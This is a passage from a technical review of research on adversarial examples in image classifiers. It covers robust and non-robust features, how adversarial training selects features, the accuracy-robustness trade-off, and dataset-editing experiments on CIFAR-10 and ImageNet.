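It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

E[min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

Non-robust features can predict the label on clean data as well as robust features do, and nothing in the standard training objective favors either kind. Among the features that predict the label, adversarial training selects those that still predict it after the worst-case perturbation.

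Whether a feature is robust depends on the attack strength ε. Suppose a feature has mean 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with variance 1 in both, and an attacker can change it by up to ε. Its correlation with the label is 0.03 on clean data, 0.01 at ε = 0.02 and −0.03 at ε = 0.06, so it is robust only at the smaller ε.

The definition also counts some features as useful and non-robust even though all their information about the label comes from a robust feature. For example, adding a large multiple of a fragile, uninformative quantity to a robust feature gives a sum that correlates with the label, but an attacker can easily reverse that correlation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that their experiments with edited datasets rule out such cases.

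### What the worst perturbation does to a linear classifier

A linear classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct, and its loss is a decreasing function h of the margin, such as log(1 + e^(−margin)). As shown earlier, a perturbation in the L-infinity ball can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖₁. In the worst case the whole shift lowers the margin, so the loss becomes

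h(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁).

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, give the general form, in which an L2 limit subtracts ε‖w‖₂ instead. They compare L-infinity training with Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. L2 training is closer to ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely removes any.

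When all weights are zero, raising wᵢ by a small amount t adds t(y·xᵢ − ε) to the adversarial margin of each example. Every example starts with the same margin, so the average loss falls only if the average of y·xᵢ, which is the feature's correlation with the label, exceeds ε. A feature at or below this threshold gets no weight. The threshold becomes approximate later in training, when examples with small margins count for more.

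*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* tests this rule on a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s in MNIST, at ε = 0.2 on the 0–1 scale. After standard training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. After adversarial training, it used only pixels whose correlation with the label was above a threshold. Accuracy on attacked test images rose from 14.95% to 74.65%, while accuracy on clean training images fell from 98.38% to 94.05%. (The published clean test accuracy of 70.05% must be an error, since an attack cannot make a linear classifier more accurate.) Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels made the classifier even more robust than adversarial training did, so choosing the right pixels was enough for robustness in this case.

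The threshold also removes chance correlations. Among N examples, a pixel unrelated to the label typically shows a correlation of around 1/√N, and standard training will use it. For linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues cite proofs that there is a default ε at which adversarial training sets every weight to zero if the outputs are random. They tested this default by predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. The adversarially trained model explained about 35% of the variation, compared with 38% for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation.

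### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

The model of Tsipras and colleagues in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* shows why this selection can reduce clean accuracy. In one version, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature x₁ equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 10,000 features are weak and independent, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

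A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. This mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by ε towards the wrong class, the mean of the average becomes (0.03 − ε)y and the accuracy becomes Φ((0.03 − ε)/0.01), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

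The table compares this average with the strong feature alone and with a combination, the sign of 0.015x₁ plus the average.

| Classifier | Clean | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Combination | 99.7% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 5.3% |

At ε = 0.02, the weak features still carry some information after the attack, and combining them with the strong feature gives higher accuracy than the strong feature alone on both clean and attacked inputs, so a robust classifier should keep them. At ε = 0.03, the attacker can move the weak features of both classes to a mean of zero. The weak features then carry no information about the label, and no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy. At ε = 0.06, the attacker can give each class the weak features of the other.

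In this model, the correlation threshold for linear classifiers is exact. If ε is at least 0.03, a weak feature does not increase the average adversarial margin, so dropping it never raises the expected loss. Adversarial training at ε = 0.06 therefore leaves only the strong feature, and clean accuracy falls from 99.9% to 95%.

Nonlinear classifiers face a similar tradeoff. For example, a classifier might have 99% clean accuracy and make all its errors on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. It then errs on a fifth of those inputs and follows the weak features on the rest. At ε = 0.06, an attacker can shift the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right until it looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier still follows the weak features four times out of five, but they now indicate the wrong class, so it gets only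 a fifth of these attacked inputs right. These inputs make up 95% of the data, so its robust accuracy is 19%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p and ε is at least twice the weak features' mean, any classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the limit is 19e, which tends to zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%. The limit holds even with unlimited training data.

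The same model gives reason to doubt the second half of the claim, that adversarial training makes representations less sensitive to noise. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature lowers the weak features' combined accuracy only from 99.9% to 98.3%, because averaging them cancels most of the noise. It lowers the strong feature's accuracy from 95% to 80.7%, because the noise in a single feature is not averaged out. Selecting robust features therefore makes this classifier more sensitive to random noise, so lower sensitivity in real networks would need another explanation.

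### Blending the data's geometry with the attacker's

The features in that model have nearly the same variance. Ilyas and colleagues studied two classes whose data vary more in some directions than in others. Inputs from class y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. If the directions are uncorrelated, the resulting classifier gives direction i a weight of μᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the variance. A direction with low variance can therefore get a large weight even if the two class means are close together along it.

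For an attacker with an L2 limit, robust training still learns the true mean, but it replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the limit grows. The formula applies to small limits and to a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

Suppose one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The narrow direction separates the classes better, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. With 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137:

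| Training | Weight on wide direction | Weight on narrow direction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an L2 attack of length 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 20.00 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Robust | 0.84 | 1.46 | 90.8% | 76.9% |

The standard classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a shift of 0.3 along the narrow direction counts as three standard deviations, whereas the attacker's perturbation is measured by ordinary length, which treats all directions equally. Robust training uses a compromise between the two measures, which moves closer to ordinary length as the limit on perturbation size grows. The narrow direction loses most of its weight but keeps some, just as ridge regression shrinks weights that Lasso would set to zero.

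The compromise also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line joining the two class means, reducing the angle between them from 76 to 49 degrees in the example. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this explains why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable objects.

### Feature purification

Linear models can change only the weight of a feature, while a network also learns the features themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved how adversarial training changes them in a network with one hidden layer. The proof makes strong assumptions:

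- Each input is a sum of a few patterns plus noise. The patterns come from a set of d mutually perpendicular ones, and only about k of them, fewer than √d, are active in any input.
- The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the pattern strengths, and every pattern matters about equally.
- The hidden neurons are ReLU units. Training changes their incoming weights, but the output weights stay fixed and the activation thresholds follow a preset schedule.
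- Adversarial training starts from a network that has already completed standard training.

Under these assumptions, standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy. Many neurons learn to detect one pattern each, but they also pick up a small amount, roughly k/d, of every other pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call this residue a dense mixture.

A simplified example with 1,000,000 patterns shows why the mixtures matter. Suppose 400 patterns are active, each with a strength of 0.05 and a random sign, so the correct score typically has a magnitude of about √400 × 0.05 = 1. Each pattern has its own neuron, which also responds to each of the other patterns with a weight of 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004. On a clean input, the mixture adds about 0.0004 to each active neuron, or 0.16 across all 400, which pushes the score towards the correct label.

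An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.01 can change each of the 1,000,000 patterns by 0.00001 in the harmful direction. Each active neuron then shifts by 1,000,000 × 0.0004 × 0.00001 = 0.004 through its mixture. Together, the 400 active neurons shift the score by 1.6, enough to reverse a typical prediction. Without the mixtures, the attacker's best option would be to change only the 400 active patterns, which would shift the score by only 0.2.

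Gradient descent builds up the mixtures because the sum of all the patterns, each multiplied by the sign of its effect on the label, always correlates with the label. Every update moves the neurons slightly in this direction, and training on clean inputs does almost nothing to reverse it. More data does not prevent this, and the mixtures would accumulate even if training started from pure patterns. Their direction depends on the data and not on the random starting weights, so the same perturbation fools independently trained networks.

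Adversarial training removes the effect of the mixtures and restores nearly perfect accuracy against every perturbation with an L2 norm up to slightly below 1/√k. The total change to the weights is small and becomes negligible as d grows. A similar theorem covers L-infinity attacks. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training cleans up a small part of each existing feature rather than learning new robust features or removing non-robust ones.

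Much of the apparent contradiction with the selection account comes from different definitions of a feature. Tsipras and colleagues treat each input coordinate as a feature, while Allen-Zhu and Li mean the whole weight vector of a neuron. In both models, adversarial training stops the classifier from adding up many tiny signals that all correlate with the label. The highest clean accuracy requires those signals in Tsipras and colleagues' model, but not in Allen-Zhu and Li's.

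In these theories, resistance to random noise is separate from resistance to adversarial perturbations. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a network with standard training tolerates Gaussian noise larger than the signal, because thresholds keep neurons inactive when their pattern is absent. The same network fails under an adversarial perturbation far smaller than that noise.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the idea on deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reached 46.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8 when it started from a network with standard training and 45.7% when it started from random weights, so assuming the first starting point seems harmless. In a 34-layer ResNet, most neurons' weights stayed strongly correlated with their values before adversarial training, as the theory predicts. But they stopped adversarial training as soon as the network reached its target accuracy, because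 neurons can drift or swap roles if it continues. The small changes they measured therefore depend partly on when they stopped.

### Is the loss of clean accuracy inevitable?

The models lead to different conclusions because they assume different arrangements of the data, and researchers dispute which arrangement real images resemble. Ilyas and colleagues point out that classes can also be arranged so that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training still finds a non-robust one.

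Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification. If images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest class will stay correct under any perturbation smaller than r. Such a perturbation leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

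They measured distances between images with different labels in four datasets, including CIFAR-10. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, the images in all four were more than far enough apart for the usual attack strengths. SVHN had the smallest separation, with its closest pair about 24 apart, while an ε of 8 requires a separation of 16. The data in Tsipras and colleagues' model do not satisfy the theorem's condition, because normal distributions extend without limit and the two classes overlap.

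But a finite sample from that model would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples, any two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. The sample would then be well separated at every ε up to 2, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new data at ε = 0.06. Separation between the images in a dataset therefore does not show whether the trade-off is inevitable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution, though they expect both to be achievable on the standard test sets.

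Their training experiments support a different argument, that most of the accuracy loss comes from poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under PGD, those figures fell to about 93% and 43.5%, so the network had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly but generalised poorly. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, reduced the problem on SVHN, raising clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Other training methods improved both, but none matched the clean accuracy of standard training.

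If poor generalisation causes the loss of clean accuracy, more data should help. Tsipras and colleagues cite a model by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) in which robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning, but a learner with unlimited data can be both accurate and robust. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, however, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew. The correlation threshold could explain this, because in a small dataset it mainly removes chance correlations, while in a large one it also removes weak features that standard training has learned to use. More data can therefore improve a robust network while it still trails a standard network in clean accuracy, perhaps by a wider margin.

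### What the models leave out

In the linear calculation, each weight adds its own penalty because the attacker can perturb every input coordinate separately. The features of a deep network all depend on the same pixels, so one perturbation affects them all at once. Suppose a is a robust feature, b is a fragile one, and a network has learned a + 5b and a − 5b. An attacker can reverse either one alone, but a perturbation that lowers one through b raises the other by the same amount. Their sum, 2a, is robust. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness for each feature separately, so their definitions can miss a robust combination of features that are individually non-robust.

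Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers learned features, but it predicts that training on a one-step attack, the fast gradient method, protects against every perturbation of the same size. Deep networks trained with FGSM often lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD, as in the experiments on catastrophic overfitting. The theorem also predicts almost no loss of clean accuracy, but in their experiments adversarial training at ε = 8 lowered it from 93.9% to between 71.6% and 73.7%. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that natural images have richer structure than sparse sums of patterns, and that the fragile parts of real features may be structured too. They leave extending the theorem to networks with many layers as an open problem.

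## Evidence from editing the training data

The theoretical models specify in advance which features an attacker can reverse. Nobody can list these features for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues instead edited training images so that, as far as possible, only robust or only non-robust features predicted the label. They then trained new networks on the edited images in the standard way and tested them on ordinary photographs.

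The experiments used L2 limits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.5. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, this limit allows each value to change by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network

To make a "robust dataset", Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD.
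2. For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. They changed the pixels of the second image by gradient descent to bring its representation as close as possible to φ(x), the representation of x in the robust network. They took 1,000 steps and set no limit on how far the image could move from its starting point.
4. They put the finished image in the new training set with the label y.

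Suppose x shows a frog and the starting image shows a truck. The finished image nearly matches the frog on every feature in the robust network's representation, and everything else in it comes from the truck. Because the starting images are chosen at random, what remains of them does not predict the label across the dataset. This argument assumes that gradient descent does not change the other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not enforce.

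As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1. The table shows how the resulting networks performed on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Clean | L2 attack of 0.25 | L2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
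| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset resists many attacks, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. The control rules out the rebuilding procedure as the cause, so the robustness must come from a difference between the two source networks' representations. This supports the claim that adversarial training filters features. The robust network's representation holds enough information to classify most images but omits or weakens much of what makes a standard network fragile.

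Ilyas and colleagues checked the result with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a different loss, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the source network, so the images do not simply encode the source network's weights.

The new network is still much less robust than its source. At a limit of 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt images it had not seen, and about 48% on ordinary test images. Part of the gap therefore comes from poor generalisation, and part from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

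An adversarially trained network supplied the features, so the experiment also does not show that robustness is possible without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues compare the experiment to distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another.

### Relabelling perturbed images

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. They chose a target class for each training image and used 100 steps of PGD to perturb the image so that a standard network would predict that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.

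In the random-label version, the target is a random class. In the shifted-label version, it is always the next class in the list, so every bird becomes a "cat", every cat a "deer" and every truck an "airplane". New networks trained only on these images had the following accuracies on ordinary test images with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
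| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs and insects. The L2 limit for this dataset was 3. Its figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If every original class has the same number of test images, always answering "dog" would score 58%, compared with 10% for guessing on CIFAR-10.

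The shifted-label result is more surprising. Every training image labelled "cat" looks like a bird, so a network that learned the visible shapes would classify ordinary birds as cats and misclassify almost every test image. The trained network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned patterns that the perturbations added and that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if adversarial examples exploited only quirks of one network, a new network trained on them would learn those quirks, which would not help it classify ordinary images. Since the new network does classify ordinary images, at least some perturbations must alter features that are useful for classification. Standard networks use such features, which adversarial training can filter out.

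Ilyas and colleagues also built the shifted-label set with an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on that set scored 5.8% against the correct labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones. The scores were 43.7% and 16.2% when the set was built with a standard network. Perturbations of the same size therefore carried far less useful information when they came from the robust network, as expected if its representation uses fewer non-robust features.

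### Random and shifted labels

A network trained on the random-label set can learn to classify ordinary images using robust features, a flaw that the shifted-label set avoids. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by only 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack raises this average to 0.1 and lowers the average among images labelled "dog" to −0.1. A new network can learn this small difference and use it to classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly.

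If the labels are swapped instead, the images labelled "cat" are all dogs, and the attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9. The feature still indicates the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do badly on ordinary images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on them alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label set but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the shifted-label set. More complex robust features might leak more, so the first figure is a lower bound. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.)

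The 63.3% figure therefore overstates how much a network can learn from non-robust features, but Goh found no sign that leakage contributed to the 43.7% figure. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage was a valid concern and said it was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-label set.

### Information from the source network

The source network was trained on correct labels, so a new network might learn what it knew from the edited data through something other than the perturbations. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this can happen without any perturbation. He trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, labelled the training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

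He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an "8". A new network trained only on these labeled pictures then classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly.

In a smaller test, the first network memorised 32 random points with random labels, so there was no general pattern to learn. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples labelled with the first network's wrong predictions, still gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Wallace concludes that learning from adversarial examples is a special case of distillation through a network's errors.

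Engstrom and colleagues replied that feature distillation was their claim. If a network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn the association from that error. The association helps on the test set only because it holds for real frogs. This answers Wallace's 32-point example, where Wallace tested the copy on points the original had memorised, because the CIFAR-10 test images were new to both networks. Whatever the new network learned from the original must therefore have been useful beyond the training set.

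A green background is not a non-robust feature, so Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not enough to establish that non-robust features exist. The evidence for them depends on both small perturbations and visible content that points to the wrong class, and only the shifted-label set has both.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. He attacked one network f while requiring ten others, trained from different random starting weights, to keep predicting the correct label. If t is the target class and y the correct one, each step moves the image x in the direction

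−(∇ₓL(f, x, t) + average over i of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, x, y)).

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second favours perturbations that the other ten networks ignore. These examples fooled f at least 98% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then used them to repeat the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
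|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity, ε = 8 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity, ε = 8 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 limit of 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit of 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible shapes but not the perturbations. He calls such adversarial examples "bugs" because they exploit oddities of one trained network rather than patterns in the data.

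He also built a dataset with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9. After an 18-layer ResNet was trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 examples, a change of 0.01 could fool it on nearly every test image, because it had distorted its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. After one epoch, before it had fitted those labels, it was still robust.

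Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing bugs will not eliminate them all. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not fool other networks and are not useful for training them, which fits a pattern Ilyas and colleagues had found. Among five architectures, those that learned best from the shifted-label set were also fooled most often by the source network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples also count against a simple version of Wallace's account. The source network assigned their labels too, but a new network trained on them did not recover what the source network had learned.

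Engstrom and colleagues also noted in their reply that networks trained on the shifted-label set followed the non-robust features more often than the visible shapes (43.7% against 16.2%). In Nakkiran's ordinary PGD results, this holds for the L2 attack, but with the L-infinity attack at ε = 8, networks followed the visible shapes more often.

If adversarial training removes bugs, a network could become more robust without changing which features it uses. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the removal of bugs from a change in features. They used four other copies of a network, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. For each adversarial example against the original network, they measured how much the copies' average output changed between the clean and the perturbed image. They then divided this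 change by the typical difference in output between two clean images from the classes concerned. A result near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a result near 0 suggests a bug.

In the table, a successful adversarial example counts as a likely bug if its value is below 0.10. The networks are 50-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack is 100-step PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class.

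| Training | Attack ε | Robust accuracy | Likely bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

In both networks, bugs are common among weak attacks and rare among strong ones. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs at small attack strengths and makes the features harder to manipulate. This conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages alone, because they depend on which perturbations PGD finds. A standard network attacked at ε = 8 still has every bug it had at ε = 1, but PGD finds changes to useful features instead.

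A more direct measurement supports their conclusion about features. They attacked the network under test using the other copies' gradients and recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled it. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.013 on the 0–1 scale (about 3.3 out of 255) for standard networks and 0.051 (about 13) for adversarially trained ones. On SVHN, the averages were 0.021 and 0.045.

The same measurement shows that robustness can improve without this kind of change. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. It raised accuracy at ε = 1 from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the share of likely bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the smallest feature-changing perturbation stayed at 0.013. Higher accuracy against weak attacks is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned more robust features.

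Bugs were also less stable than other adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial examples at ε = 16 and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. However, their method assumes that copies of a network share features but not bugs, which they acknowledge may fail for some architectures and datasets.

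### Entangled features

The editing experiments treat robust and non-robust features as separable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns that robust features detect. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose.

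To test whether robust and non-robust features are independent, researchers trained networks on random-label and shifted-label sets, in which mainly non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the networks should do no better than chance.

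On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-label network scored between 21% and 24% on the rebuilt test sets. Leakage could explain that result, so the shifted-label network is the better test. Robust features should push its accuracy below chance, but it scored between 11% and 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11% if the classes are equally common, the shifted-label network scored between 22% and 24%.

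The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and gradient descent may have produced the result by adding non-robust features to the rebuilt images along with the robust ones. In that case the test images did not isolate robust features, which would also weaken the conclusion Ilyas and colleagues drew from their robust dataset.

Crawford and colleagues reproduced the robust dataset and attacked a network trained on it with L-infinity perturbations. At ε = 3, that network's accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a standard network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at ε = 8 were likely bugs, so most of them worked by changing features.

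They then repeated the rebuilding with the network trained on the robust dataset as the source. The new images mostly looked like their random starting images, as in Ilyas and colleagues' control. They should have looked like the classes they were labelled with if the network had learned only robust features. Standard training had apparently produced a network that used non-robust features, even though the training images were built to exclude them.

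Entanglement between robust and fragile features would explain why a fixed set of images can pass on only part of the effect of adversarial training. An image that preserves a dog's shape for a robust network also contains smaller patterns, such as the texture of the nose, and standard training does not stop a new network from relying on them. On this account, adversarial training filters features by penalising fragile ones throughout training.

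### Tests on other learning tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful in general. They note that a meaningless mark stamped on every image of a class would also predict the label. In their view, a real feature should help with several kinds of learning, not only learning from labels.

They built robust and non-robust datasets by Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilding method and used them to train networks on three tasks without labels:

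- Contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image.
- Masked-image modelling, which fills in missing patches.
- Diffusion, which removes added noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.791 with the robust dataset and 0.433 with the non-robust one. Across all the CIFAR-10 tasks, including ordinary learning from labels, the lowest ratios were 0.791 and 0.307, respectively. On Tiny ImageNet, the lowest were 0.672 and 0.134.

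Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks.

The comparison puts the non-robust dataset at a disadvantage. In the robust dataset, the visible picture matches the label, but the non-robust images mostly show the random starting picture, and the label refers to a faint pattern added to it. Training a network without labels doesn't favor preserving this pattern over the visible picture, so the network's features may give the linear classifier little information about the pattern, however useful the pattern is.

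Li and colleagues' results also do not contradict the main point of Ilyas and colleagues, who define usefulness by correlation with the label. A shortcut that works only when learning from labels can still make image classifiers fragile, and adversarial training can still remove it. But the results are evidence against treating non-robust features as general knowledge about the classes.

Li and colleagues also tested the robust dataset, using AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 4. When the source network had been trained against L2 attacks, a new network trained with labels reached 12.37% accuracy, or 4.27% without data augmentation (random flips and crops). With a source network trained against L-infinity attacks, the new network reached 3.52%, and the weakest of the four learning methods gave 0.23%. They infer that robust features alone may not make a network robust, because some of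 the weakness lies in the model rather than the data.

Crawford and colleagues reject that inference. In their experiments, networks trained on robust datasets failed mainly because they relearned non-robust features, so the low accuracies do not show how a network with only robust features would behave. Both groups agree that the robust dataset falls far short of adversarial training, but they disagree about whether a network that used only robust features would still be vulnerable.

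### Superposition

Superposition may also cause adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one feature alters the readings of others.

Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features in random directions. Two directions typically overlap by about 0.025 (the average absolute cosine between them). In an ordinary image with 20 active features, each of strength 1, the overlaps have mixed signs and add an error of only about 0.14 to the reading of any one feature. If an attacker could shift all 10,000 features by 0.01, each in whichever direction adds to the error, that reading would change by about 10,000 × 0.025 × 0.01 = 2.5, compared with only 0.01 if the attacker shifted that feature alone by the same amount.

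The result resembles the dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, but the cause is different, because their mixtures build up during training even when every pattern has its own neuron. If superposition is the main cause, adversarial training might help by making the network store fewer features or reduce the overlap between them, without necessarily making the individual features that remain more robust.

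This account could explain Nakkiran's bugs, because the overlaps depend on how each network happens to arrange its features. It could explain adversarial examples that transfer only if different networks arrange their features in similar ways. Edited datasets cannot settle whether the account is right, because they show what a new network can learn from an image but not how it stores what it has learned.

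## Evidence from examining representations directly

Researchers examine a trained network's activations directly to find out what it stores. They reconstruct images from the representation, or measure how and in which layers an attack changes it.

### Different images with the same representation

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, began with a weakness of standard networks. They took a source photograph x₁ and an unrelated target photograph x₂, and searched for the change δ that brings their representations closest together:

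min over δ of ‖φ(x₁ + δ) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

In a standard network, gradient descent makes the two representations nearly identical while x₁ + δ still looks like x₁. The network therefore gives nearly the same scores to two images that a person would easily tell apart.

Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of search to build their robust dataset. Engstrom and colleagues studied the images this search produces, using 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet. Their adversarial training used seven PGD steps and an L2 limit of 3 on the 0–1 scale. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that limit is enough to change every value by about 2 out of 255. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD with the same limit.

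| Dataset | Training | Clean | L2 attack of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The search ran for 10,000 steps and could move the image any distance. In the adversarially trained networks, it produced images that shared the target's main features, but not every detail. This happened whether it started from another photograph or from Gaussian noise. In the standard networks, the result often still looked like the starting image.

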